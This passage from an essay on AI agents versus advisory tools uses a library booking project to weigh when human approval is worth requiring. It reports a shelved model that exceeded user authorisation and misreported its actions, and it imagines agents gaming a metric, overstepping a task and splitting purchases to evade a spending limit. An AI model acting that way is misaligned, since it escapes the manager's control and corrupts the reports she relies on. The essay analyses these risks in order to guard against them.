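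Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an instant algorithm can at most double the speed. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, the human players at first chose most of the moves and later picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

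Gwern adds that a system allowed to act can learn more, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent that may try two versions of the telephone form with staff will find out which is quicker, while an adviser has to wait for somebody else to try them. He also argues that an agent can always match a tool by confining itself to giving advice. If $G_1$ is the set of things a tool may do and $G_2$ contains all of these and more, then

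$$\max_{g \in G_2} U(g) \ge \max_{g \in G_1} U(g),$$

where $U$ is what the system tries to maximise. This is correct if the system can identify the best option, but $U$ may differ from the benefit to the library. An agent that tries only to minimise missed bookings does little harm while all it can do is suggest reminders. Once it can also make the booking page more tedious, the extra option improves its score and leaves the library worse off.

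Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy partly answers the argument about speed. The library's test of reminders takes 15 months, or about 65 weeks, so a manager who spends a week deciding whether to run it adds only about 1.5% to the total time. The delay matters much more for small jobs, where approval could take longer than the work. *Superintelligence 15* observes that a daily check might slow the system only slightly, whereas requiring a person to understand every internal decision would slow it enormously.

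Unlike the library's choice, chess has a complete specification, so anyone can establish that a human player's intervention lost the game. The manager may be making the same kind of mistake if she rejects the agent's estimate of how many residents read text messages. But if she chooses the accessible page because she gives more weight to blind residents, no test can show that she is wrong. There is therefore a much stronger case for letting the agent estimate what a project would do than for letting it decide whose benefit matters most.

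Gwern's best reply is that people can formally keep the final decision but lose it in practice. He describes signs that operational pressure was turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps. Mitchell and colleagues similarly observe that people are more likely to believe a wrong answer from a system that is usually right. Gwern expects competition to remove people from the decision, while Mitchell and colleagues want better mechanisms for keeping them in it.

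### Which projects need approval

The manager's attention is limited, so the library has to decide where to use it. Let $q$ be the chance that a project is one she ought to refuse, $H$ the harm if it goes ahead, $v$ the chance that she would notice the problem, and $c$ the cost of her time. Approval is worth requiring when

$$v \times q \times H > c.$$

Suppose a reviewer spends a quarter of an hour, worth £5, on each project, ought to refuse one project in 50, and notices 80% of the bad ones. If a bad change to a staff screen does £40 of harm, each review of such a change saves an average of $0.8 \times 0.02 \times £40 = £0.64$, so the agent should go ahead without her. If a bad project involving residents' telephone numbers does £5,000 of harm, each review saves an average of £80.

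Now suppose the agent sends her 60 requests a week. Reviewing them properly would take 15 hours, so she starts approving them unread and notices only 4% of the problems. A review of a project involving telephone numbers now saves £4, less than her time is nominally worth. The library should keep these reviews, because each of these projects still carries an expected harm of £100. It should let the agent make small, reversible changes alone, so that the manager has time to read the requests that matter.

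This gives the library a reason to extend permission gradually. It could start with recommendations and prototypes, and compare the agent's forecasts with the results before raising the budget. Agents have a poor record of predicting the results of their own experiments, which is a good reason to keep the first budget small. A good record on staff screens would also be little evidence that the agent should contact residents, so the library would need to assess each permission separately.

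### Exceeding a task and choosing one

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers have yet to make models reliably stay within their permissions, even when those are narrower than permission to choose what to build. The company made the decision in September 2026, having planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision but gave no new release date.

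OpenAI calls the first problem one of "scope authorization", which Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* explains as whether a model stays within the limits of its permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe. But it had become less likely to get "lazy" when a task was difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it meets an obstacle.

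In these tests, a model exceeded its assigned task, which is different from choosing a task when invited to. Suppose a librarian asks an agent to repair the spreadsheet export, and it also redesigns the staff booking screen because the old one was confusing. The agent has exceeded its task, even if the new screen is better. If it were working under the library's mandate, it would be allowed to make the same change, provided that staff could reverse it within a day. The Astra decision is therefore not evidence that an agent would choose bad projects. But a model that doesn't stay within a small task is a poor candidate for a large mandate, especially if it also misreports its work, because the manager would rely on its reports to judge its choices.

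A broad mandate also makes a violation harder to recognise. With the export, a reviewer can check whether the repair required each file that the agent changed. When the purpose is to keep the rooms in use, an agent can justify almost anything. It might advertise the rooms to businesses, which would fill them and leave the knitting group without one. The purpose does not settle whether this is allowed, and the persistence that helps an agent finish a difficult project could also help it find a reading of the mandate that permits the next step.

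Small permitted steps can also add up. If the library had set a limit of £50 per purchase but no monthly total, the agent could spend £1,000 in 20 purchases without breaking a rule. A monthly limit on the payment card prevents this. The meaning of "for all residents" can't be limited in this way, so the mandate should require the agent to stop and ask when two reasonable readings would lead to different projects. The manager should also check the agent's actions against records the agent cannot edit, such as the bank statement and the text company's delivery log.
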